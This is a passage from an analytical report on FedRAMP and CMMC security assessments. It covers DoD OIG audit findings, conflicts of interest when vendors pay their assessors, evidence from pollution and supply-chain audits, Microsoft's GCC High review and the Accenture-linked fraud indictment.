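Neither lapse looks dangerous in itself. They matter because DIBCAC applied what it took to be the purpose of a requirement, while the auditors applied its wording. A candidate fails if it misses even one requirement, so the choice between purpose and wording decided the result. C3PAOs have to interpret the same requirement for every contractor they assess.

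DoD OIG asked DIBCAC to retest the requirement at every C3PAO already authorized. DIBCAC offered to review 25% of the C3PAO assessments from the previous two years and to give its inspectors more training, but DoD OIG considered 25% insufficient. DIBCAC also told the auditors that it planned to have an independent quality official observe or review a sample of its assessments.

### Three complaints

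The auditors also reviewed three complaints that the Department's hotline had received in 2023. One was about DIBCAC's assessment of the candidate that had failed on 23 requirements. It alleged that DIBCAC had not supplied guidelines in advance, read all the candidate's documents, explained the findings or provided a way to appeal. The auditors found that DIBCAC had done the first three. DIBCAC had no formal appeals process at the time but improvised one, and it upheld its original result. It adopted a formal process in November 2023.

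Another complaint alleged that DIBCAC inspectors had told a candidate to download restricted security documents about its cloud providers. The auditors found no evidence of this.

The remaining complaint was about the Cyber AB's own accreditation. Its contract had required it to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, by April 30, 2023, but it missed that deadline. In November 2023, the Department changed the deadline to 24 months after the start of the revised CMMC program, so DoD OIG considered the Cyber AB compliant.

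### The Department's defense

DoD OIG mainly recommended that the CIO set up a quality assurance process to confirm that a firm has met every requirement before it is authorized. The acting CIO agreed only in part, replying that CMMC was designed to rely on an accreditation body that complies with ISO/IEC 17011. That standard covers quality assurance, and other accreditation bodies check compliance through peer review. The CIO added that the program office talked regularly with the Cyber AB and that the CIO's office oversaw the contract.

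There is a reasonable case for this approach. ISO/IEC 17011 requires an accreditation body to have procedures for judging firms and to monitor the people who judge them. Experienced outsiders would then examine how the body works, and could well discover a practice such as accepting email addresses as proof of employment. If the Department had to recheck every application itself, it would lose much of the benefit of delegating the work.

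The auditors responded that ISO/IEC 17011 would cover the Cyber AB but not the program office or DIBCAC, which also decide whether a firm is authorized. The Cyber AB did not have to comply with the standard until December 2026 at the earliest and would keep authorizing firms in the meantime. The auditors also could not confirm that the CIO's oversight was happening, because program officials said they did not review the authorization records for accuracy and completeness.

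The timing is the most damaging of these points because the Department was relying on a safeguard that was not yet in place and whose deadline it had already extended once. A later peer review might improve the Cyber AB's procedures, but it would not by itself show whether firms authorized years earlier had met the requirements.

DoD OIG had asked the Cyber AB to check employment records where a C3PAO claimed to employ its assessors. The CIO replied that the Department could not force C3PAOs to employ assessors as permanent staff, which did not address that request. The Cyber AB's current list requires a C3PAO to "identify and maintain an association with" a lead assessor, another assessor and a quality reviewer, but it does not specify what evidence of the association a firm must provide.

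### What has happened since

DoD OIG made ten recommendations. It closed one when it published the report, because the new CMMC rule already required quality reviewers to be certified assessors. It classified four as resolved but open, meaning the Department had agreed to adequate action but had not yet proved that the action was complete. The other five were unresolved. In spring 2026, DoD OIG still listed eight as open.

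| Recommendation | Reply from the Department | January 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that firms meet every requirement before authorization | Rely on ISO/IEC 17011 and contract oversight | Unresolved | Open |
| Confirm that every firm has signed the agreement and code | The Cyber AB says all have signed | Resolved | Open |
| Require certification for quality leads | The new rule covers this | Closed | Closed |
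| Verify existing quality leads' certification | Check during reauthorization | Resolved | Open |
| Check employment records of new firms' staff | The Department cannot require permanent employment | Unresolved | Open |
| Check employment records at existing firms | Same reply | Unresolved | Open |
| Recheck all requirements at reauthorization | Use the same process as for the initial authorization | Resolved | Open |
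| Make firms report changes immediately | Change the Cyber AB's contract and procedures | Resolved | Open |
| Mention group accounts in the assessment guides | The NIST standard is already clear | Unresolved | Open |
| Retest inactive accounts at every authorized firm | Review 25% of recent assessments | Unresolved | No longer listed as open |

A recommendation can remain open even if the Department has acted on it. For the missing agreements, for example, DoD OIG was waiting for copies of the signed documents. But the auditors had asked for that check within 30 days, and the item was still on the list more than a year later. The retesting recommendation is no longer on the list, which suggests that DIBCAC eventually satisfied the auditors, though the list gives no details.

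It is unclear whether the Cyber AB has met its deadline to comply with ISO/IEC 17011 and complete a peer assessment. Counting 24 months from December 16, 2024, when the revised program took effect, the deadline is December 16, 2026. The federal rule also allows 24 months but counts them from "DoD approval", without giving a date.

The Cyber AB has made some progress. Travis said in November 2024 that it had brought in the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a large and established accreditation body, as a partner and subcontractor (Friedman, 2024, *CMMC accreditation body brings in internationally recognized group*). ANAB has already shown its own compliance through peer assessments (ANAB, *International Recognition*), but its standing does not automatically pass to the Cyber AB.

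In July 2026, Cybersec Investments became the first C3PAO to earn full accreditation under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection firms, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersec Investments Becomes First Accredited CMMC C3PAO* (2026). That suggests the accreditation side of the program is working, but it does not prove that the Cyber AB has passed its peer assessment. The Cyber AB's August letter mentions its successful DIBCAC inspection but not a peer assessment.

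The CMMC rule still names the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, although ISO published a new edition in March 2026. The Department will presumably have to amend the rule before C3PAOs can move to the new edition.

By August 2026, about 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates from C3PAOs, according to the Cyber AB. The first C3PAO gained accreditation only in July, so nearly all of those certificates must have come from firms that were authorized but not accredited. DoD OIG had found the checks for authorization inadequate.

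## Who pays the assessors, and does that bias their reports?

In both programs, the company being assessed chooses its assessor, negotiates the fee and pays it. It can also hire a different firm for the next assessment. For example, ProPublica reports that Kratos replaced Coalfire as the assessor of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for government customers, but does not give the reason for the change.

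An assessor that reports serious problems may lose a client to a more forgiving competitor. This gives assessors a motive to be lenient, but nobody appears to have tested how much it affects FedRAMP or CMMC reports. In studies of pollution audits and factory inspections, auditors reported fewer problems when the audited company was their customer.

### How the vendor became the customer

When FedRAMP was starting in 2012, agencies could still pay the assessors. In its guidance that year, FedRAMP left the choice of assessor and the question of who paid to the contract between the agency and the cloud provider. It promised agencies template wording to use when deciding who should pay, and noted that agencies "typically" required the provider to pay. It also allowed security teams inside government departments to apply for accreditation as assessors.

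The same guidance relied on ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection firms, to guarantee independence. A firm can meet the standard's impartiality requirements and still need the client's business next year.

By 2026, official policy was that providers pay their assessors. FedRAMP says this saves taxpayers money. That is a good reason to charge providers, but it does not explain why they should also choose the assessor. Providers could instead pay a set fee into a common fund, and FedRAMP could assign each assessor and pay it from that fund. Taxpayers would save nearly as much, since they would pay only to run the scheme.

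In its August 2026 letter to the Defense Department, the Cyber AB called CMMC's "private-sector, market-based, industry-led approach" the opposite of bureaucracy. This market is expensive for small contractors. Trey Hodgkins, a consultant on federal technology sales, told the trade news site ExecutiveGov that many small businesses pay $50,000 to $100,000 for a C3PAO assessment, and another $50,000 to $100,000 for consulting to prepare for it. He thinks the Pentagon needs thousands of C3PAOs, rather than the 110 or so it had in August, to bring fees down.

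### FedRAMP's attempts to find out the price

FedRAMP does not know what most assessments cost, although its 2022 statute requires it to review those costs regularly. In January 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* proposed that providers report the total cost, hours of work and dates of each initial and annual assessment. For services under the older Rev5 requirements, the assessor would have had to sign a statement confirming the figures, or risk losing its recognition for at least six months. FedRAMP promised not to share figures that identified a company, even within the government, unless the law required it.

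Thirty commenters responded to FedRAMP's proposal to require reporting of assessment costs. According to FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), their main objection was that the figures were proprietary and had nothing to do with assessing security. They also argued that cloud services differ too much in size and complexity for their costs to be comparable. Some warned that companies might falsify the numbers to protect themselves. FedRAMP dropped the requirement, agreeing that it was unreasonable and describing the assessment as part of a commercial agreement "that does not involve the government". It now cites the episode as its example of public comment overriding a proposal.

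A week later, FedRAMP dropped a plan to publish the prices of cloud services, assessors and advisers on its Marketplace. The plan was part of RFC-0021, a broader proposal to expand the Marketplace, and FedRAMP kept or modified most of the rest. FedRAMP reported that "pretty much all" commenters from industry, which buys and sells the assessments, had raised concerns, while "pretty much all" commenters from the agencies that rely on the assessments had strongly approved.

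The commenters were right that a high fee for a complex service and a low fee for a simple one don't indicate the quality of either assessment. But data on hours would have been useful even without a precise comparison. If an assessor spent 40 hours on a large cloud platform that had taken the previous assessor 800, FedRAMP would have good reason to ask what the new assessor had skipped. The proposal did not mention this use of the data. FedRAMP wanted the data to satisfy the statute and to see how its new rules affected costs.

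### When does a lenient report pay?

Suppose an assessor finds a serious weakness and can either report it fully or tone it down. A simple model compares what the firm risks in each case:

- **r** is the added chance that a strict report loses the client.
- **V** is the value of that client's future fees, after the cost of doing the work.
- **d** is the chance that someone catches the leniency.
- **P** is what the firm loses if that happens, including penalties and other clients.

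A strict report has an expected cost of r × V, and a lenient one has an expected cost of d × P. A firm that cares only about money will therefore be lenient if the chance of detection, d, is below the break-even value of r × V / P.

In an invented example, r is 0.4, V is $600,000 and P is $10 million. A strict report then costs the firm an expected $240,000, and the break-even chance of detection is 2.4%. If the firm thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught, a lenient report costs it an expected $100,000, which is $140,000 less than a strict one. At a 5% chance, a lenient report costs an expected $500,000, which is $260,000 more than a strict one.

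The next table changes one assumption at a time. All of its numbers are invented.

| Situation | r | V | P | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 | $600,000 | $10 million | 2.4% |
| Smaller firm with less to lose | 0.4 | $600,000 | $1 million | 24% |
| Much larger client | 0.4 | $3 million | $10 million | 12% |
| Mild penalty for the original firm | 0.4 | $600,000 | $500,000 | 48% |
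| Third party assigns the assessor | 0.05 | $600,000 | $10 million | 0.3% |

A small firm is harder to deter from biased reporting because it has less business to lose, while one good client is worth as much to it as to a large firm. Large firms have a similar problem internally. The manager responsible for a client may lose a bonus if the client leaves, but a penalty for a biased report would come years later and fall on the whole firm.

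Better oversight raises d. If the government retested one assessment in 20, and a retest exposed a lenient finding half the time, d would be 2.5%, just enough to deter the firm in the original example. Retesting one in five would raise d to 10%, which still would not deter the smaller firm or the one with the much larger client.

Even that much retesting would be a big job for CMMC. DIBCAC had assessed 357 organizations by October 2024, according to the preamble to the Defense Department's CMMC rule in the Federal Register. The Department expected C3PAOs to do 4,452 assessments in the program's fourth year. Retesting a fifth of them would take about 890 inspections in one year, roughly two and a half times DIBCAC's total as of October 2024. The forecast is now out of date because the program's second phase has been suspended, but the suspension also gives DIBCAC time to expand.

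Having a third party assign assessors lowers r. A client that cannot dismiss its assessor has less power to punish a strict report, so even a small chance of detection is enough to deter a lenient one. The example leaves r at 0.05 rather than zero because the client might still choose whether to buy other services from the firm. Mandatory rotation has a weaker effect. In its last permitted year with a client, a firm has no future assessment fees from that client to protect, but it may still want a reputation for leniency to attract the next one.

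The model leaves out the money an assessor saves by doing less work. If a superficial assessment saves $60,000, the benefit of leniency in the original example rises from $240,000 to $300,000, and the break-even chance rises to 3%. The model also leaves out professional pride and treats r as positive for every client. Some providers want to learn about their weaknesses before an attacker does, and others prefer a strict assessor because they expect FedRAMP to reject a thin report. For those clients, r could be zero or negative.

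### A trial that changed who hired the auditors

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to compare two ways of hiring auditors. Under the existing system, each factory with high pollution potential hired and paid a private firm to visit three times a year and measure what came out of its pipes and chimneys.

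The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable, despite safeguards that looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed specified qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while the work at a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

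The trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly left about half under the old system and changed four things for the others:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which they had raised for the study.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
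- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% of the plants exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

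The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, since auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. In response, the plants' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties, cleaned up.

Many of the auditors worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. The difference therefore came from changing the terms on which the firms worked, not from replacing bad firms with good ones. This is worrying for any program that depends mainly on selecting the right firms.

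### Was it the payment?

The trial cannot isolate the effect of who pays the auditor, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Someone other than the plant paid the auditor, but the plant also could no longer choose its auditor, and auditors were subject to rechecks and were paid more. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately.

They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would keep choosing lenient ones. Rechecks would only weakly deter leniency if it still won auditors business. Without rechecks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant.

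There is some evidence that the rechecks and accuracy bonuses had effects of their own. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.257 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This comparison over time was not randomized, so something else could have caused part of the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate under the old system, in which plants still paid their own auditors, soon after the engineers rechecked one of their clients in that group.

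The 80% figure should not be applied to cybersecurity. In Gujarat, fees were below the cost of the work and the regulator barely read the reports. FedRAMP and agency staff do read assessment reports and can send them back. FedRAMP's assessors may also charge enough to do the job properly, but FedRAMP has given up the chance to check.

Pollution measurements are also easier to repeat than security assessments. An engineer can take another sample from the same pipe ten days later with the same equipment. A cloud provider may have changed its software by then, and some security requirements call for judgment about whether a written policy is good enough. A second assessor can still retest many requirements, such as whether administrators need two proofs of identity to log in. Repeating a penetration test is much less informative, because finding a different way in doesn't show that the first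 team was lenient.

Random assignment would also be more expensive for security assessments than for pollution audits, because a security assessor has to learn how a complicated system works, while a pollution auditor spends about a day at the plant on each visit. Duflo and colleagues suggested that in complex fields such as financial auditing, a regulator could assign an auditor for several years. That would spread out the cost of learning the system while still preventing the client from dismissing a strict auditor.

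### Payment in supply-chain audits

A study of factory inspections comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Big brands often require their suppliers to pass audits on matters such as child labor, wages and fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Sometimes the brand paid for the audit, and sometimes the factory or an intermediary did.

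Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or intermediary paid, or 5.9 instead of 6.5 in an average audit. The analysis adjusted for each factory's fixed characteristics, such as industry and country, so the difference does not simply reflect better factories paying for their own audits. It also adjusted for the auditors' training and experience, among other things.

However, the brands nearly always decided who would pay, so payers were not assigned at random. The researchers' interviews suggested that brands did not base this choice on a factory's performance, but an unmeasured difference could still explain some of the gap. The researchers also had no independent rechecks like those in Gujarat, so they could count the violations that auditors reported but not those that auditors missed.

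An 8% drop is much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat, though the studies measured different things. One possible reason is that the brand usually decided which factories to audit, and factory managers had less opportunity to shop for an easy auditor. In FedRAMP and CMMC, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor.

Payment was only one of several influences on how many violations auditors found. Audit teams found 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. Teams with more in-house training found more, and all-male teams found fewer than mixed or all-female ones. A FedRAMP provider that keeps the same assessment firm for its annual assessments may see the same people every year, so familiarity could add to the effect of payment.

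Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* summarizes Short and Toffel's review of the wider research on private auditors. Auditors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client, can sell it other services, face more competition, receive payment directly from the client, or have less training. FedRAMP and CMMC set training requirements and restrict consulting, but they allow direct payment and competition. Hodgkins's proposal for thousands of C3PAOs would increase competition. Fees would probably fall, but contractors would also find it easier to replace a strict assessor, which would raise r in the model.

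Research on credit ratings offers some support for the other half of that calculation, the value of the client. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Counting violations also misses some of the ways a client can influence a report. Factory auditors told Human Rights Watch that clients had asked them to delete findings, or to leave the more serious ones out of the report and pass them on orally or by email. Someone at the company may learn of those problems, but a buyer who reads only the report will not.

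### The defense of the current system

GSA told ProPublica that the system creates no "inherent conflict of interest" for professionals who honor their ethical duties and their contracts. Companies also commonly hire the accountants who audit their books, and many of those accountants report problems, so an assessor with a conflict of interest can still write an honest report.

But the statement assumes the answer, because an auditor who meets ethical expectations is, more or less by definition, one who resists pressure from the client. Agencies need to know how many assessors resist that pressure when doing so loses them business. FedRAMP itself has acted as though some might not. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP encouraged assessment firms to tell its reviewers confidentially about problems they were unwilling to raise with the client or put in the report. GSA did not answer ProPublica's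 questions about this practice, but said the correct process is to record such problems as formal findings.

Reputation is a better argument. A large assessment firm may have hundreds of clients, and a scandal over one could drive away many others, which raises P in the model. Clients may also pay more for a trusted firm because its reports should get through government review with fewer questions. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's poorly functioning audit market.

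Reputation only helps if someone can tell good work from bad. The government sees the finished report but seldom repeats the tests, so an assessor that wrongly passes a weak control may keep its good reputation for years. The client is often more able to notice the mistake but has little reason to complain about one in its favor. Duflo and colleagues also pointed out that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States had not kept reports reliable without government oversight, although a market with a few large firms should reward good reputations.

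A firm that loses its accreditation loses all its FedRAMP work. That is a severe penalty, but Gujarat's auditors could lose their certification too. The threat's effect depends on how likely a lenient firm is to lose its status. Accreditation bodies mostly examine a firm's procedures and staff, and DoD OIG found that in CMMC even the checks for authorization were unreliable.

Legal liability could discourage assessors from biasing reports in favor of the clients who pay them. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to. In 2021 the Justice Department announced that it would use the law against contractors that knowingly misrepresent their cybersecurity. An assessor that falsified test results to help a client win a federal contract could face a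 very large penalty.

The word "knowingly" covers deliberate lies and reckless disregard of the truth, but not ordinary carelessness. An assessor that tested too little, or gave its client the benefit of the doubt on a difficult judgment, would be hard to sue. ProPublica found no public sign of a cybersecurity fraud case against anyone involved in approving GCC High.

The law probably does more to discipline the clients. Wiley Rein's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes To Cloud Authorization Process* (2026), a law firm's note to industry, warns cloud service providers and users about the False Claims Act. CMMC's yearly affirmation gives a careful defense contractor reason to want an assessor that will find its mistakes first. A less careful contractor might see an easy pass as protection, because it could later cite the certificate as evidence that it believed its own affirmation.

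## What happens when a vendor withholds or hides information from its assessor?

An assessor needs the vendor's cooperation, because the vendor controls the system, the documents and the engineers' time. Commercial pressure may lead an assessor to tone down what it has found, but a vendor can also keep it from finding a problem at all. A report can therefore mislead its readers in three ways:

- The vendor does not hand over the evidence, and the assessor reports favorably without it.
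- The vendor deceives the assessor, for example with false documents or a staged demonstration.
- The assessor knows about a problem and leaves it out.

Readers usually can't tell from the report whether any of these has happened. The best-documented case is Microsoft's GCC High. FedRAMP's reviewers spent years requesting evidence, and then FedRAMP approved the service without it.

### The diagrams Microsoft did not produce

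Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a set of Office 365 services for sensitive government information. In March 2026, ProPublica reconstructed its FedRAMP review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Coalfire handled the first assessment for Microsoft. The Justice Department then did its own evaluation, approved GCC High by early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. The GCC High package reached FedRAMP in April 2020.

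Around that time, GAO found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had then approved many packages with details missing. FedRAMP's reviewers began to examine new packages more closely. For GCC High, they asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams.

FedRAMP requires providers to encrypt data in transit so that anyone who intercepts it can't read it. An assessor has to check this for each connection between servers, and a large service can have many. An email, for example, might pass through one server that receives it, another that scans it for malware and another that stores it. A server often has to decrypt a message to work on it, then encrypt it again before sending it on. A data flow diagram shows each connection and marks where encryption and decryption happen. Without it, an assessor could confirm that ten connections use encryption and miss an eleventh that doesn't.

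Microsoft told the reviewers that drawing this for every service was too challenging, so they suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy that left out where the data was encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP supplied a template showing the detail it wanted. According to former reviewers, Microsoft's diagrams never showed that much detail, and the review never got past Exchange. They said Amazon and Google routinely provided it.

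John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". He conceded that Microsoft's drawings always lacked something, but blamed the lack of a standard. Microsoft also said it had found other ways to share the information. Bergin's complaint about the missing standard has some merit, since a vendor can't tell when it has satisfied an unwritten requirement. But the template partly addressed this problem, and Microsoft could presumably have listed the points of encryption in a table if diagrams were the difficulty.

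Microsoft may not have had a complete map of its products to withhold. Two people involved in building cloud services for federal customers told ProPublica that the company's engineers had struggled to map its products, which relied on decades-old code. The assessor lacks the evidence whether the vendor withholds it or cannot produce it, but the second case is arguably more worrying for customers because the vendor may not know where its own encryption has gaps.

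### What the assessors reported in private

Coalfire and Kratos, which later replaced it, both told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could not get complete information about Microsoft's GCC High. They reported this through a confidential channel that FedRAMP encouraged. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both firms "readily admitted" it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a sufficient assessment. Kratos still officially recommended the service.

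Kratos disputes this account. It stands by its assessment, says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required, and "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It describes its conversations with FedRAMP as ordinary collaboration. Microsoft said it knew of no private channel and that its openness with auditors made one unnecessary. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. GSA said such problems belong in formal findings.

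The account of what the two firms admitted comes from one anonymous person, so it could be exaggerated. If it is right, the official report gave readers more confidence than its writers had. An agency deciding whether to use GCC High would see Kratos's recommendation but not the private warning. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence can issue a standard statement, called a "disclaimer of opinion", that they reached no conclusion.

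People who had worked with FedRAMP told ProPublica that the channel revealed problems the government might otherwise never have known about, but they acknowledged that it undermined the purpose of independent assessors. FedRAMP had little reason to invite private warnings unless it suspected that official reports were leaving things out. This is a reason to trust other reports from the same period less, because an agency reading one could not know whether the assessor had told FedRAMP something different. A private warning also gives the vendor no chance to correct a mistake or fix the problem.

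FedRAMP believed Kratos "should be pushing back" more on Microsoft, according to the former reviewer, and put the firm on a corrective action plan. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors additional training. It kept its recognition, and in November 2026 its FedRAMP Marketplace entry, *Kratos*, listed 50 assessments and a recognition date of August 2012.

Training can improve an assessor's questions, but it doesn't give the assessor power to make a client answer them. Kratos could have recommended against the service or refused to finish, but either choice would have risked losing a very large client. If Kratos had already confided its difficulties to FedRAMP, other firms could also conclude from the plan that it was safer to keep quiet.

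### From rejection to authorization

The review dragged on until the summer of 2023, when Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorized. They stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, then spoke with the White House's chief information security officer and came away believing he had support to hold Microsoft to the same standards as everyone else.

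In October 2023, Conrad ended the review. His email to Microsoft listed 480 hours of staff time and 18 "technical deep dive" sessions. FedRAMP still lacked the diagrams after that work. The staff time equals about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over three years, which is modest for a product of this size. Conrad told Microsoft that it would have to start over if it still wanted authorization. One of the reviewers told the Justice Department that whenever the team had managed to see inside a "black box", it had found an issue.

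Microsoft objected, and Bergin looked for allies in government. A Justice Department official told ProPublica that Bergin had pushed the department to "throw around our weight". At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. Melinda Rogers, who had approved GCC High for the department and had since become its chief information officer, supported him.

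### Must FedRAMP accept the findings of assessors it approves?

Bergin later told ProPublica that judging a product's security was the job of assessors such as Kratos. If FedRAMP chose the auditors and then refused to accept their answers, he said, "that's not a 'me' problem". He thought FedRAMP should have taken its complaints to Kratos.

Microsoft has a good argument about fairness. It had hired a recognized firm, paid for the required assessment and obtained a favorable result. If FedRAMP can redo any assessment, vendors pay for a judgment that settles little, and reuse saves much less time than it should. FedRAMP had also known about the missing information since 2020 and could have rejected the package then, before so many agencies were using the product.

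But recognition is only what FedRAMP's guide calls a "minimum bar" for firms, and it does not guarantee that any particular report is sound. The 2024 White House memorandum, issued after the meeting, also set an expectation that FedRAMP would "assess and validate" providers' complex architectures and encryption schemes, which implies that an assessor's signature does not end the inquiry.

FedRAMP did take its complaints to Kratos, through the corrective action plan, but Kratos could not supply the missing evidence because Microsoft had it, if anyone did. If the former reviewer's account is accurate, the assessors also gave FedRAMP a favorable report while privately telling it they had doubts. Bergin's argument would then have required FedRAMP to accept the report even though the assessors trusted it less than what they had said in private.

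### How existing customers made refusal difficult

FedRAMP's rules allowed agencies to use GCC High during the review, and the Justice Department's approval had put it on the Marketplace as "in process". Other agencies took that approval as a sign that the product met federal standards, and by 2024 several depended on it.

The defense industry did too, because contractors could use a service equivalent to a FedRAMP-approved one, and Microsoft sold GCC High as equivalent. In April 2024, Microsoft security architect Richard Wakeman told customers in *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)* that Kratos had "successfully assessed" the service and that Microsoft was working with FedRAMP on any "outstanding administrative concerns". Six months earlier, Conrad had told Microsoft that FedRAMP still could not see the service's security gaps.

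According to Wakeman, a service could qualify as equivalent by completing every step toward authorization except FedRAMP's own review. A contractor relying on equivalency was therefore relying on Kratos's report in place of FedRAMP's review, which had found the evidence inadequate. Wakeman also pointed out that many C3PAOs were using Microsoft's government cloud, including GCC High, when their own systems passed DIBCAC's inspection. Some of the firms that certify defense contractors therefore kept their own data in a service whose encryption FedRAMP could not fully assess.

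Contractors began to worry that they were breaking the rules, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP about the delay. Rogers kept pressing for approval, according to former GSA and FedRAMP employees. She had won praise for modernizing the department's technology, and without FedRAMP's approval she would have been the official responsible if hackers broke in. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and said the hiring had "absolutely no connection" with her decisions about GCC High. According to Microsoft, Rogers maintains that FedRAMP improperly dismissed extensive work by the department's own evaluators.

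Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team put the diagrams aside and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. It got through only two services, Exchange Online and Teams. Wakeman's post had listed 18 for Office 365, some of them bundles of several products. Even so, the team found "fundamental" problems, including with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

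The same summary warned that refusing authorization would affect agencies already using the product. The team judged it a "better value" to approve the service with conditions for continued oversight. FedRAMP did so on December 26, 2024, attaching a cover report that listed the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks. In November 2026, FedRAMP still listed the service as certified in Class D, its highest class.

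There were rational grounds for this decision. Moving whole departments to another product would have been expensive and might have created new security problems, and the Justice Department considered GCC High an improvement on its old data centers. But the agencies' reliance on GCC High was not evidence that it was secure, and it meant that finding the product insecure would have more serious consequences.

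Microsoft told ProPublica that it never received the team's findings and that it has met the conditions. When ProPublica read some of the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said he would have expected such language to accompany a rejection. In Microsoft's public reply, *Built on Trust* (Lorimer, 2026), vice president Paul Lorimer called the reporting "flawed" and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". He described the conditions as normal practice for "residual items" but did not address how many services the final team had examined.

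GSA defended the program without answering questions about GCC High. It told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. By that measure the cover report was useful, since agencies could at least learn from it that a lot was unknown. But an agency with few security staff would have trouble getting information from Microsoft that FedRAMP could not get in four years.

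The assessors' role mattered mainly at the start. If Coalfire had formally reported in early 2020 that it could not assess the encryption, the Justice Department might have withheld its approval, leaving other agencies with none to follow. By late 2024, a stricter report from Kratos would probably have changed little. FedRAMP's own reviewers had documented the problem twice, and FedRAMP approved the service anyway.

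### The Accenture indictment

Microsoft's reviewers knew they lacked evidence, but in a case now before a federal court in Washington, prosecutors allege that a manager gave assessors false evidence.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) announced the indictment of Danielle Hillmer on December 10. Hillmer oversaw the security assessments of a cloud platform used by the Army and other agencies. Prosecutors accuse her of concealing its deficiencies from third-party assessors in 2020 and 2021, and of telling others to hide "the true state of the system" during tests and demonstrations. She faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison for wire fraud and five for each obstruction count.

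Court papers call her employer "Company A", which ProPublica identifies as Accenture. The government has not charged the company. In 2023, Accenture disclosed that the Justice Department was investigating whether employees had made "inaccurate submissions to an assessor", according to Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025).

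The fullest account of the allegations is in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, an opinion from June 2026. Press and legal reports on the indictment fill in some details. Prosecutors allege this sequence:

- In March 2020, Hillmer's company submitted a request to change the platform that misrepresented more than 100 security controls.
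- In June, an outside firm warned her that more than 100 controls and readiness requirements were not in place. The government later identified the firm as Kratos.
- In July, she approved a readiness report for FedRAMP High, the level for the most sensitive unclassified data.
- In December 2020 and May 2021, the company submitted security plans that described controls such as multi-factor authentication as "fully implemented".
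- In July 2021, the platform obtained a provisional FedRAMP High authorization, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ brings individual criminal charges for FedRAMP fraud*.
- In August and September 2021, assessors and Army officials received presentations with old diagrams that misrepresented the platform's technology.

FedScoop's *DOJ says government contractor misled agencies about platform’s FedRAMP compliance* quotes a private chat from July 2021 in which an employee wrote that they had "dodged" the multi-factor authentication problem for now. Hillmer allegedly replied with a fingers-crossed emoji.

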